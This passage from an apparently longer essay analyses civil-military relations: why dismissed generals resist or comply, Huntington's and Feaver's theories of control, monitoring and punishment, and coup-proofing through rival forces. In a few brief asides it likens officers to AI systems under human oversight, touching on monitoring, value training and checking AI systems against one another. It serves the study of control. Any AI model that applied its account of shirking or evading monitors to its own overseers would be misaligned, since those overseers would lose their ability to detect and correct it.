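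The dismissal plainly triggered the revolt in Pakistan, which began within hours of the announcement and aimed first to reverse it. Sharif had also forced out Musharraf's predecessor, Jehangir Karamat, a year earlier, and Karamat had gone quietly. Many officers resented his departure, and by several accounts the senior commanders had then agreed not to let it happen again. When Musharraf's dismissal was announced, each could therefore expect the others to resist. Sharif seems to have counted on Musharraf's absence, but he needed to surprise the generals who were still in Pakistan.

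The evidence about Niger is weaker. On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum. Press reports, citing people close to Bazoum, said he had been about to remove the guard's commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had held the post since 2011. Tchiani himself blamed corruption and the government's failure to contain jihadist insurgents (allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, 2026). Both explanations could be true, and Singh warns that motives are hard to establish even after hours of interviews, because some plotters who blamed a recent event turned out to have been planning for years.

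The army's reaction in Niger is much better documented than Tchiani's motive. On the first day, Bazoum's office announced that the army was ready to attack the guard. The next day, the army's command endorsed the coup and said it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the forces. The guard was a small part of the armed forces, but it held the president, and the other commanders accepted a coup they had not chosen rather than fight in the capital.

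In Russia the order was aimed at an organisation, the Wagner mercenary company. On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry told "volunteer formations" to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Wagner's head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused, and President Vladimir Putin backed the ministry. On 23 June Prigozhin accused the ministry of striking a Wagner camp, which it denied, and the next day his men took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. He called off the mutiny that evening under a deal brokered by Belarus. Afterwards he said he had acted to stop Wagner's destruction, not to overthrow the government. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes Singh's definition of a coup attempt, which requires an intent to overthrow the government. If Prigozhin's account is true, the mutiny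 falls outside that definition.

No large army unit openly joined Wagner, but few tried hard to stop it. This is what the game would predict if commanders were waiting to see who would win. The ministry had also given Wagner three weeks' notice that it would be shut down, and had let it keep its weapons.

A principal whose dismissal order is obeyed can still be removed by the armed forces, as happened in Egypt. In August 2012 President Mohamed Morsi retired the defence minister, Field Marshal Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, with a medal and an advisory post, and promoted General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi in his place. The army accepted Sisi, who came from its own senior ranks, but eleven months later he removed Morsi from office.

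### Why dictators purge early

A ruler usually wants to dismiss a general after a quarrel, a lost battle or a rumour of disloyalty. Each also gives other officers a reason to doubt that everyone will follow the successor. In the two-commander game, a public quarrel might lower B's estimate of A's obedience from 0.7 to 0.5. B then resists a dismissal he would have accepted a month earlier. The quarrel also warns the general that he may be dismissed, so he can sound out his colleagues beforehand. Sharif dismissed Musharraf after months of recrimination over a failed military operation in Kargil, in the disputed region of Kashmir.

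The political scientist Jun Koga Sudduth collected data on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Sudduth found that dictators tend to purge when their rivals are temporarily too weak to respond, not when they feel most threatened, as many scholars had assumed. Purges are especially likely just after a dictator takes power in a coup, and the victims include the people who put him there. A likely reason for rivals' weakness at that point is that the coup's success has just shown every officer which side the others joined, and new plotters need time to find one another.

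A ruler's early months are not safe everywhere. In the Middle East and North Africa, plotters have tended to strike either soon after a change of ruler or very late in a long reign. A failed coup gives the ruler another chance to dismiss people safely, because it exposes his enemies and gives him an excuse to remove them. Dictators have used such moments to concentrate power rapidly, so a ruler who dismisses people only when it is safe may become impossible to remove.

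Elected leaders who copied this by purging their generals on taking office would ruin the army's professional standing. But Sudduth's finding implies that they should not wait for a crisis to find out whether their orders of dismissal are obeyed.

### Making obedience the expected thing

Announcing a dismissal publicly helps get it obeyed because every officer learns of it at once and knows that the others have too. Truman announced MacArthur's removal to the press, so no officer in Tokyo could pretend the order was only a rumour. Pakistan's announcement was also public, but it failed because the generals had already decided what to do. Publicity helps most when the person leaving takes part in it. A photograph of Zaluzhny beside the president probably did more than any decree could, because a revolt would have needed him as its leader and the photograph showed that he accepted his removal.

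A clear successor matters because even willing officers need to know whom to obey. Ideally, the successor already commands troops who are used to following him, as Syrsky and Ridgway did. Sharif's choice, by contrast, was an engineer by background who ran an intelligence agency and commanded no corps. A rule that names the deputy as successor in advance is safer than a choice made on the day of the dismissal, because it gives rivals for the post less to gain from delay.

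The other officers also need to know that they will not be dismissed next. Capozza argues that where losers expect a purge, people who might have stayed neutral act first to protect themselves. Capozza also argues that indiscriminate terror topples regimes, while selective terror protects them. For a government that does not use terror, the equivalent of selective terror is to dismiss one person for a stated reason without harming the careers of that person's staff.

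Routine rotation does the most to make dismissal ordinary. If every commander leaves after three years, his departure doesn't imply wrongdoing or give his friends a grievance to rally around. Each handover also gives thousands of people practice in obeying a new commander and lets them see one another do it. Tchiani had led the same guard for 12 years, long enough for many of its members to have served under no one else. But rotation also removes commanders who have just learned a war or a region, and a government that extends the term of a general it finds indispensable loses the benefit of rotation when it needs it most.

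All these measures make officers expect one another to obey, whether or not the dismissal is lawful. A president planning an executive coup can therefore use a well-practised handover to replace the officers who would refuse him. A timetable fixed by law offers some protection, because an early removal then stands out and legislators can ask why it happened. If the president sets the timetable himself, rotation may only make a purge look routine.

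### The dismissals nobody records

The cases of Pakistan, Niger and Wagner are famous because soldiers revolted, but most dismissed officers leave quietly. When President Donald Trump dismissed General Charles Brown as chairman of the US Joint Chiefs in February 2025, less than halfway through his term, there was no serious doubt that the armed forces would accept it. Anyone who reasons from the famous cases will overestimate the risk of revolt, and lists of coups cannot correct the error because they omit dismissals that officers obeyed.

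But the record is also biased in the other direction, because some principals never try to dismiss a general they expect to refuse, and these cases leave even less of a trace than quiet dismissals do. If no general in a country has ever resisted dismissal, the reason may be that the army is obedient or that the government has been too afraid to give the order.

Better evidence comes from comparisons whose cases were not chosen because a revolt occurred. Sudduth's data include purges that nobody resisted and years in which leaders purged no one, so they can be used to study when rulers dare to act. Karamat and Musharraf are useful to compare because the country, the office and the prime minister were the same, though two cases cannot isolate one cause. Individual cases show how a dismissal can fail, but not how often. Estimating that would require listing every dismissal of a senior commander,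 including the uneventful ones, and recording who the successor was, how much warning the commander had and whether his colleagues had already made up their minds.

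## Professional norms, monitoring and punishment

Officers must learn to expect one another to accept a dismissal, and they learn this partly from training and partly from fear. If every officer has heard for twenty years that soldiers stay out of politics, each can assume that the others have heard it too. Officers who have watched a disobedient colleague lose his career will also doubt that others want to risk the same punishment. Samuel Huntington based his theory of civilian control on professional training, and Peter Feaver later based a rival theory on monitoring and punishment.

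### Autonomy in exchange for obedience

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Huntington proposed a bargain between civilians and officers. Civilians decide whether to use force and for what purpose, and they let officers plan and run the operations without interference. In return, officers stay out of politics and serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state". Huntington called this *objective control*. *Agency Theory*, an article on civil–military relations in Africa, reports that it works only if officers form a profession, which Huntington defined by expertise, responsibility and a sense of belonging to a distinct body.

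The bargain was attractive because it seemed to escape the guardianship dilemma. Huntington thought that autonomy would make officers both better at war and weaker in politics. In his encyclopedia entry *Civil-Military Relations*, he writes that professional officers are jealous of their own limited field but recognise their incompetence outside it, and so accept a subordinate role.

Armies of this kind are fairly new. Until the nineteenth century, most European officers were aristocrats who also led in politics and society. Prussia opened its officer ranks to educated men of any class in August 1808, and other states copied its schools, examinations and staff system. In 1896 the Italian theorist Gaetano Mosca was still amazed that huge standing armies obeyed civilians, and called their obedience a most fortunate exception in human history.

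The alternative is *subjective control*, in which civilians deny officers a separate sphere and make the army share the interests or outlook of the people in power. Communist states took this furthest, placing political commissars alongside military commanders. Huntington objected partly because "civilians" are never one group. In the encyclopedia entry, he complains that people who call for civilian control usually mean control by their own side. An army tied to one party may be very obedient while that party governs, but the next government inherits an army loyal to its rival. Subjective control therefore offers little protection against an executive coup.

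Objective control should do better, because the same officers serve each lawful government in turn. But Huntington's officer serves whoever holds *legitimate* authority, and someone has to judge whether a president who has cancelled an election still holds it. An officer who has learned to stay out of politics is poorly prepared to make that judgment.

The sociologist Morris Janowitz doubted that officers could keep politics at such a distance. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), he argued that the line between war and peace was blurring and that armies were turning into "constabulary forces", with duties closer to policing than to all-out war. Their officers would need to understand politics and absorb many of the values of the society they served, but Janowitz relied on education and military honour to keep them out of party politics. Some writers class this as subjective control, although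 he wanted soldiers to share the values of a whole society rather than those of a ruling party. Feaver objects that Janowitz and Huntington hardly differ on how civilians control officers from day to day. Both expect officers to submit voluntarily, Huntington because civilians leave them alone and Janowitz because officers share civilian values.

### When professional pride points the other way

The political scientist Samuel Finer argued against Huntington in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that professional pride can push officers into politics. In Huntington's summary of the argument, professional officers may see themselves as servants of the state rather than of the government in power, put military security above everything else, or object when a government uses them to keep order at home. All three motives come from taking the profession seriously, and MacArthur's remark about the people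 who "temporarily" hold executive office is a fair example of the first. Finer concluded that officers also need a separate belief in civilian control. Without it, they may still stay out of politics for fear of splitting the army or ruining it in a failed coup.

Huntington's theory would become true by definition if he replied that officers who seize power have stopped being professional, because he would be counting obedience as part of professionalism while also using professionalism to explain obedience. *Agency Theory* suggests treating autonomy as a reward officers receive for obeying. The theory can then be wrong, since it predicts that officers will obey when civilians leave them alone and become restless when civilians interfere.

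Huntington wrote that professional standards justify disobedience if a statesman orders something militarily absurd and the matter has no political side. This exception is hard to reconcile with civilians' right to be wrong, and somebody must decide which orders are purely military. In *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations*, Feaver (2015) gives that decision to civilians, describing the boundary as a dotted line that they draw and may later move.

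Finer's first motive, putting the state before the government, can also be useful, because an officer who refuses to keep a defeated president in office is acting on it. Huntington's training to avoid politics does not teach officers to distinguish that case from one in which they dislike a lawful policy.

The political scientist Alfred Stepan took the criticism of Huntington further in a 1973 article on Brazil and Peru, where soldiers had seized power in 1964 and 1968 respectively. *Origins of the “New Professionalism” of the Brazilian Military* (2018) quotes his aim, which was to explain how an ideology of "new professionalism" arose and helped to expand the military's role in politics. He contrasted it with an "old professionalism" of the kind Huntington admired. An officer preparing for a foreign war can excel at his job without knowing anything about land reform, but one preparing to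 fight insurgents at home starts to see land reform, trade unions and the economy as military questions. Better training then makes him feel qualified to do more of the government's work.

Stepan's argument fits Desch's finding that internal threats endanger civilian control the most. Huntington's defenders can answer that internal security was the wrong task for Brazil's officers, and that objective control still works for armies focused on external threats. But the theory then applies to fewer countries, and only while wars stay separate from politics.

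### What autonomy cost in Afghanistan

In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), Brooks argues that Huntington's norm does damage even in the United States, where generals are not plotting coups. Her main case is President Barack Obama's review of the Afghan war in 2009. Obama's overriding aim was to stop al-Qaeda from attacking the United States. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, wanted 40,000 more troops for a campaign against the Taliban insurgency. He used the word "defeat" fourteen times in his report, which someone leaked to the *Washington Post* in September. When officials asked him on 8 October what he meant by it, he said he really meant "degrade", but when they asked whether this smaller aim would need fewer troops, he said it would not.

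Civilians at the meetings kept asking about corruption in the Afghan government and the shelter Pakistan gave the Taliban. By most accounts, the military leaders passed over both. Vice President Joe Biden preferred a smaller mission aimed at al-Qaeda. McChrystal dismissed that option in two pages. When the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs worked out a compromise of 10,000 to 20,000 extra troops, the chairman, Admiral Michael Mullen, barred it from leaving the Pentagon. In late November, Obama approved 30,000 troops.

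None of these officers disobeyed an order, and Obama could have dismissed any of them. But a principal who can decide without the agent's consent still needs the agent to offer options that the agent dislikes, and Obama's officers were reluctant to do so. McChrystal later recalled telling his staff that they were technicians and would "use the Sam Huntington model here".

Brooks thinks the norm taught officers to expect a clear goal from civilians and then to offer military means of reaching it. General Martin Dempsey, a later chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, observed that elected officials ask what their options are before they decide what they want. Officers who expect to hear the goal first may see this as incompetence. The norm also gives officers an excuse if the war goes badly, because they can say that they asked for the troops and civilians refused.

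Giving commanders more freedom can also leave civilians badly informed. In his first term, President Donald Trump gave commanders much more freedom and said he was letting the military do its job. In October 2017 the American command in Afghanistan began classifying its figures on the performance and casualties of Afghan forces, and in April 2019 it stopped assessing which districts the Taliban controlled. John Sopko, the inspector general who reported to Congress on the war's reconstruction spending, said almost every measure of success or failure was now classified or nonexistent. Trump kept full authority over his commanders but had fewer ways to notice a reason to use it.

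Brooks shows a pattern, but it is harder to show that Huntington's norm caused it. Large organisations usually guard their independence and favour their own plans, and she accepts that the norm magnifies an interest officers would have anyway. In her survey evidence, the share of veterans of senior posts who thought resigning in protest was a proper response to an unwise order rose from 28 per cent in the late 1990s to 63 per cent in 2013. Brooks takes this as a sign that officers who think of themselves as apolitical don't see the politics in what they do, but perhaps many of them never absorbed the norm. Neither reading suggests that civilians can rely on the norm.

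### Working and shirking

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver assumes that officers have aims of their own and asks why they comply anyway. He adapted his theory from economists' work on employers and employees. An officer "works" when he does what civilians want and "shirks" when he doesn't. A general who fights hard for an aim that civilians did not choose is shirking, and so is one who leaks, delays, or exaggerates the cost of a plan he dislikes. *Agency Theory* compares advice from such a general to advice from a car mechanic, who knows what is wrong with the car but also profits from the repair.

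In its simplest form, the theory says that shirking pays when

gain from shirking > chance of detection × punishment

In an illustrative case, an officer gains 3 by shirking and loses 5 if civilians detect it and punish him. If they detect shirking 30 per cent of the time, his expected punishment is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so he shirks. If they detect it 80 per cent of the time, his expected punishment is 4, so he works. The threshold is 60 per cent, where his expected punishment equals his gain of 3.

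Economists often assume that punishment follows detection automatically. Feaver dropped that assumption because a president may detect a general's misconduct and still not dare to punish it. The expected punishment must therefore be multiplied by the chance that civilians will carry it out.

| Chance of detection | Chance of punishment once detected | Gain from shirking | Expected punishment | Choice |
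|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | Shirk |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Work |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | Shirk |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | Shirk |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Work |

If civilians punish only half of the shirking they detect, this officer shirks even when they see everything he does. If his gain from shirking falls to 1, light monitoring is enough. That might happen because he agrees with the policy or would be ashamed to undermine it. Feaver's model includes honour in this way, as something officers want alongside autonomy and their preferred policies. Huntington and Janowitz can then be read as offering ways to reduce the gain, much as AI developers try to train a system's values so that they can rely less on monitoring it.

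Civilians also choose how closely to watch the military, and watching takes time, money and goodwill. The mildest tools Feaver describes are careful selection of senior officers and the promise of more autonomy for those who comply. The next mildest are "fire alarms", his term for outsiders with their own reasons to report trouble, such as journalists, think tanks, conscripts and rival services. For example, an air force that wants the army's money will readily tell Congress that the army's estimates are padded. Fire alarms require little from civilians, but outsiders can only guess at what happens in private, as the press did about MacArthur's trip to Formosa.

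"Police patrols" are investigations that civilians start themselves, including audits, inspections, hearings and compulsory reports. They reach further into the organisation but depend heavily on the records it keeps, as Sopko found in Afghanistan. Civilians can also narrow the task by writing the rules of engagement or the war plan, or give it to someone else.

Civilians can punish officers they catch by monitoring them more closely, cutting budgets, dismissing them, retiring them at a lower rank and pension, or court-martialling them. Feaver adds punishments outside the law, from a private rebuke to Stalin's shooting of thousands of officers in the 1930s. Budget cuts are a clumsy penalty because they harm a whole service and the country's defences when only one admiral may be at fault.

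Monitoring works much better on actions than on advice. An inspector can establish whether a division moved when the president told it to, but not easily whether a war needs 40,000 more troops or only 20,000. An officer who pads the estimate therefore has little to fear from even a harsh punishment. Better surveillance may encourage this kind of shirking. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that as officers see their autonomy disappearing, they will do more unspoken bargaining over how much the president commits to a crisis. *Principled Agents*, a later extension of the theory, adds that presidents' policies are often ambiguous and that each American service interprets them through its own culture. An officer may then depart from what the president wanted while sincerely believing that he is carrying it out.

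### The American record

Feaver tested his theory mainly on the United States. In 1957, Huntington had predicted that the country could get through the Cold War only if its society moved towards the conservative values of its officers. American society instead became more liberal, and civilians kept interfering in military matters, but the country still outlasted the Soviet Union. This is strong evidence against Huntington's prediction, but weaker evidence against the milder claim that professional training helps.

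Feaver's explanation, as summarised in *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003), is that Cold War officers often disagreed with civilian leaders but still did what they were told, because civilians could easily monitor them and seemed likely to punish them if they didn't. MacArthur's dismissal did much to create that expectation of punishment, because if an unpopular president could remove a national hero, an ordinary general could hardly expect to be safe.

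In the 1990s civilians still monitored officers closely, but officers shirked more. Their views had moved further from those of civilian leaders, so they had more to gain from shirking. A 1986 law had given the chairman of the Joint Chiefs more power, and the chairman, Colin Powell, was popular and good at politics. President Bill Clinton had an uneasy relationship with the armed forces and seemed unlikely to punish officers who shirked. This is roughly the situation in the third row of the table.

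The theory fits both periods, but it has enough variables to fit many others. Researchers cannot observe how much punishment officers expected, and even the amount of monitoring is open to dispute. Owens, for example, reports both that civilians monitored intrusively in the 1990s and that there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years. Desch attributes the same decline in control to the end of the Soviet threat, and comparing two periods in one country cannot show which explanation is right.

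Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare MacArthur's insubordination with Powell's success in blocking Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. They link punishment to how much the issue matters to the civilian leader and whether the military supports punishing the offender. They drew these conditions from the two cases, so the cases cannot also confirm them. But the second condition is awkward for a theory in which civilians control officers by threatening them, because it means Truman's threat against MacArthur depended partly on other generals' support.

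### Who punishes the generals?

Feaver admits in *Armed Servants* that the power to punish "rests on a normative foundation", meaning the military's willingness to accept punishment. He therefore limited his theory to countries where soldiers already see themselves as the civilians' agents. This limit is reasonable for a study of American policy disputes, but it excludes the real test of effective revocability, an agent who refuses dismissal.

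Each of Feaver's punishments needs people to carry it out. A court martial needs officers to judge the accused and guards to hold him. Dismissing a general works only if the sentries at his headquarters stop letting him in. These people can also work or shirk. Fear of punishment may keep the sentries in line, but then someone has to be willing to punish the sentries, and someone else to punish that person. Either the chain ends with people who enforce the rule because they believe in it, or it runs in a circle, with each person enforcing it because he expects the others to.

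The circular version can hold for decades and then fail quickly. In the illustrative case, with a 0.8 chance of detection, the officer works as long as he puts the chance of punishment at 0.75 or more. Suppose he hears that the military police would hesitate to arrest him, and his estimate drops to 0.7. His expected punishment falls to 2.8, less than his gain of 3, so he shirks even though the law, the inspectors and the official penalty have not changed.

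*Agency Theory* argues that Feaver gave up too early on countries whose soldiers have no tradition of obedience, because a weak government can rely on neighbouring countries to punish disobedient soldiers. In 1998 the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, intervened in Lesotho after a suspected coup. The African Union excluded Mauritania after soldiers took power there in 2005, though that did not reverse the coup. With outside help, a government does not have to depend on its own soldiers to punish other soldiers, provided that the neighbours' armies obey their own governments. But few governments would invade a neighbour to make one general retire, and none could do so if the neighbour were a great power.

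Feaver now gives norms more weight than he did in his 2003 model, which treated honour as one of an officer's preferences. His 2025 reassessment emphasises shoring up norms. On the podcast Chalkboard Politics, he said that the American system depends on trust and self-restraint, partly because the Constitution divides civilian authority between branches of government. An officer whom the president accuses of shirking may have friends in Congress who think he is working. Feaver is now closer to Huntington on the importance of training, but not on military autonomy, because he holds that civilians have the right to be wrong about military operations too.

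Many voters do not seem to share that norm. In a 2013 survey cited by Brooks, 83 per cent of American civilians agreed that in wartime the president should basically follow the generals' advice. Voters may therefore punish a president who dismisses a general for giving bad advice.

Legislation cannot easily replace norms. Saideman (2026) points out that a law forbidding retired officers to speak would violate their right to free speech, so the public can only expect them to speak responsibly. Maurer (2026), in *Defining the Civil-Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law and Practice*, warns that writers use "norm" too loosely and that unusual conduct does not necessarily break one. He suggests that civilians' right to be wrong may simply describe their legal authority, and that it may also be a norm if both sides regularly act on it. This distinction between legal authority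 and a norm resembles the one between formal and effective revocability.

Maurer's main example is the February 2025 dismissals, which included General Brown. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also removed the head of the navy, the air force's vice chief of staff, and the senior uniformed lawyers of the army and the air force. An American president may remove officers from their posts at will, but in peacetime he cannot expel them from the service at his own discretion. The legal scholar Steve Vladeck has suggested that removing the lawyers may have broken statutes that protect their independent advice. Hegseth said he did not want lawyers whose purpose was "to attempt to be roadblocks to anything".

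In Feaver's model, dismissals like these make officers expect more punishment for shirking, so they should work more. But the dismissals also make it riskier for officers to tell a president that his order is illegal. The model does not distinguish between shirking and refusing an illegal order, because it measures only whether the agent does what the principal wants. Feaver wrote that the republic does better with "foolish working" than with "enlightened shirking", which is good advice about a lawful policy that an officer thinks is mistaken. He does not extend it to crimes, and in the podcast he stressed that officers learn to refuse illegal orders. But if a president alone decides whom to punish, the fear that keeps generals dismissible can also deter them from refusing such orders.

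Civilians can also erode the norm that makes officers accept punishment. Urben (2025), in *Politicization of the Military*, argues that politicians who draw the armed forces into party politics weaken both civilian control and the military's tradition of neutrality. An officer has much less reason to respect his dismissal if he thinks he lost his post for his supposed party loyalties rather than for incompetence. If a president fills the vacancies with his own supporters, the next president may feel obliged to replace them.

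## Rival forces and loyal commanders

A ruler who cannot rely on his officers' training or their fear of punishment can try to arrange the armed forces so that a coup would fail. He can give the most sensitive posts to relatives, raise a second army near the capital and have several intelligence agencies watch everyone. *Coup-proofing* means taking measures to make officers less likely to attempt a coup or to succeed in one. *Counterbalancing* is a form of coup-proofing in which the ruler keeps some armed forces outside the regular military's command so that they can resist it. A ruler can use these measures on officers he does not trust, whereas Huntington's bargain depends on officers accepting it.

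### Relatives, guards and informers

Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad seized power in November 1970 and was still in power almost thirty years later. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) asked how Asad, Saddam Hussein in Iraq and the Saudi royal family had lasted so long in a region where soldiers had attempted 55 coups between 1949 and 1980, about half of them successfully.

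All three regimes gave the posts that mattered most in a coup to people who would fall with the ruler. Asad relied on fellow Alawites, a religious minority, and Saddam on people from his tribe and his home town of Tikrit. Saddam married two of his daughters to key officials, and used the ruling Baath party's files on members' tribal ties to decide whom to place close to him. This dependence embarrassed the party enough that in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe or locality.

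A trusted group is usually too small to both police a country and fill a large army. Alawites were 12 per cent of Syria's population. Men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 per cent of the population, so even if every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, there would be only 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. Quinlivan compares this with about 2 police officers per 1,000 people in the United States and 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 in Northern Ireland during its conflict. The Alawites could therefore just about police the country, but they could not also fill an army big enough to fight Israel. A single division needs about 10,000 junior soldiers, which would take every young man from a community of more than 70,000 people, so a ruler who wants a large army has to arm people he does not trust.

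Quinlivan argues that a parallel army must be able to fight any disloyal units near the capital, but doesn't need to match the regular army or win a civil war. It needs the same heavy weapons as those units, and it should report to the ruler by some route other than the defence ministry. Saudi Arabia put its regular army in bases along the borders and placed key National Guard garrisons between the army and the capital. The Guard recruits from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929.

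Iraq's Republican Guard had about one brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980. By 1987 Saddam feared losing, and he expanded the Guard to 28 brigades. Tikrit could not supply that many men, so the Guard took in competent officers from the regular army and drafted college students. It became Iraq's best fighting force, and Saddam had reason to fear it. After the Gulf War of 1991 he formed a Special Republican Guard, whose tasks included protecting him from the Republican Guard.

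Security services also need watching. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, who ran security for the Baath party, came close to overthrowing the government despite poor organisation and little political support, because he was the only security chief. Iraq then created more security agencies and gave them overlapping duties. Syria had at least three major agencies, each able to work at home and abroad. Asad mostly telephoned his subordinates himself, and by one account only three or four security chiefs were allowed to call him. Many of Iraq's security men could not have changed sides because of what they had done for the regime. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison held by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived.

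More surprisingly, the three governments trained their regular officers well. Quinlivan thinks this made coups less likely. A skilled officer sees that he might have to defeat the parallel army, so he wants several times its strength before he attempts a coup. To get it, he has to recruit more units and send more messages, and each message gives the security agencies another chance to catch him.

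The system had its hardest test in Syria, where the threat came from one of the ruler's own guards. Asad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, four brigades that made up the largest force in Damascus. After Asad fell ill in late 1983, he suspected that Rifaat meant to replace him. In February 1984 the Special Forces and the Republican Guard deployed in the capital against Rifaat's men, and the two sides faced each other for weeks. Rifaat backed down after meeting his brother in person. Asad then sent him to Moscow on a plane full of senior officers, let him settle comfortably in Geneva, and cut the Defence Companies down to an ordinary division on ordinary pay. Asad could remove Rifaat only because he had other guards and offered his brother a safe way out.

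Quinlivan's cases cannot show how well coup-proofing works in general, because he picked three regimes that had survived. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Coups became rarer in the region, but rulers who stayed in office for decades still ran a high risk of falling to one. On this account, sophisticated coup-proofing ends the rapid succession of coups and gives a ruler more time, but it does not make officers generally less inclined to attempt one.

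A second army also gives a ruler little protection against other threats. A foreign invasion removed Saddam in 2003. Asad's son Bashar fled Damascus in December 2024 as rebels closed in and much of his army stopped fighting. Paine's model describes this kind of disloyalty, and a second army does little to prevent it.

### Whether rival forces stop coups

The political scientist Erica De Bruin set out to test counterbalancing on failures as well as successes. Her dataset (De Bruin 2021) covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and records how each was commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed. De Bruin (2021) says in *6+1 Questions* that she used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, press reports and memoirs by coup participants.

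De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data of this kind with sixteen case studies. She found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but that these rulers do not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force also raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

De Bruin had earlier quantified the first result in an article for *Foreign Affairs*, reposted as Strategic Study India's *Coup-Proofing for Dummies* (2014). About 40 per cent of coups succeeded on average, and paramilitary counterweights cut the risk of a successful coup by half. The success rate was 21 per cent in countries with three or more overlapping forces, and 14 per cent where ethnic or party loyalties tied the counterweights to the ruler. These appear to be simple comparisons, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap. The 40 per cent average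 is also lower than the success rate of about half in the main lists of coups, presumably because the sample is different.

An effect of that size would matter a great deal to a ruler. If officers have a 5 per cent chance of attempting a coup in any year and 40 per cent of attempts succeed, the ruler has a 2 per cent chance of losing power to a coup that year. A rival force that halves the success rate cuts his risk to 1 per cent, and attempts would have to more than double to leave him worse off. But a newly announced force may not be able to fight yet. If the announcement raises the chance of an attempt to 8 per cent while the success rate stays at 40 per cent, his risk rises to 3.2 per cent. The yearly chances of an attempt are invented to illustrate why a ruler may be in most danger while he is still building the force.

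It is unclear whether creating new forces provokes coups. Officers may resent losing money, recruits and status to a rival, and some may decide to act before the new force is ready. But a ruler who hears rumours of a plot is also more likely to create a new guard, in which case the risk of a coup existed before the guard did. De Bruin favours the first explanation but accepts that her data cannot rule out the second, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her 2020 book.

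The kind of force seems to matter. New popular militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin's case studies fit this pattern only loosely. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and their rulers survived, while Mali's ruler created a militia and was overthrown. But Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah was also overthrown after creating a presidential guard, which the statistics suggest is one of the safer choices. Cuba is hard to classify, since De Bruin's 2014 article describes Fidel Castro's new forces as militias.

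The economist Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He thinks her findings are consistent with that view, and would have liked to see whether her result on coup success holds under other measures of counterbalancing.

### Why some soldiers fight back

A rival force might defeat a coup in two ways. It can make it harder for plotters to agree on a plan in advance, because the forces in the capital have separate commanders who seldom meet. It can also fight back once the plotters act. De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that resistance mattered much more than trouble with coordination.

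Members of a presidential guard have good reason to resist a coup. The ousted ruler could use them to fight his way back to power, so the new government will want to disband or demote them. It may promise not to, but once it is secure it has little reason to keep its word. Their commander's situation therefore differs from that of the two brigade commanders in the earlier game, who each did best by joining the other. If the winners would leave the guard's commander with nothing, he doesn't gain by joining them, even if he is sure that the rest of the army has.

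Other officers are probably less likely to think the plotters have won while a well-armed unit is still defending the palace. In Venezuela in 2002, plotters removed President Hugo Chávez and held the presidential palace until his guard drove them out.

Additional forces therefore protect a government only if their members expect to lose from a takeover. A guard that expects to prosper under the new rulers may join them, and one with a grievance may lead the coup, as Niger's presidential guard did in 2023. The same condition would apply if a government bought AI systems from several suppliers in the hope that they would check one another.

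### Fighting with a divided army

The forces that protect a ruler from his army also make that army worse at fighting wars. Powell points to the money that a rival force diverts from the regular military. Quinlivan's evidence suggests that the distribution of the best troops and weapons does more damage.

Shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together in October 1973, both had received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave its T-62s to new front-line brigades, which crossed the Suez Canal and led the offensive in the Sinai. Syria gave most of its T-62s to two armoured divisions and Asad's Republican Guard, and held these units back. Three infantry divisions with older equipment made the opening assault, when Syria had the advantages of surprise and a carefully prepared plan. The T-62s joined the battle later, in a series of desperate attempts to break through.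 The Guard fought as a single brigade in a battle between divisions, and seems to have lost much of its armour in one attack on the third day.

Comparing Syria with Egypt is useful because their armies fought the same enemy with the same tank from the same supplier. But Syria also had a military reason for holding back its best divisions, which were meant to exploit a breakthrough that the infantry never made. The terrain differed too, and Egypt's offensive later went badly. Coup-proofing is a better explanation for the Guard having the new tanks than for Syria's defeat.

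Caitlin Talmadge made such comparisons more systematically in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), which pairs North Vietnam with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq. She looks at how armies promote officers, train, arrange command and share information, because a ruler who fears a coup has reasons to interfere with all four. He promotes loyal officers, limits large exercises, sends orders around the normal chain of command and discourages officers from talking to one another. North Vietnam's leaders had little fear of a coup and avoided most of these measures. South Vietnam's leaders relied on them, and their army often fought badly despite plentiful American equipment. Iraq fought better late in its war with Iran, after Saddam had eased these controls on part of his army.

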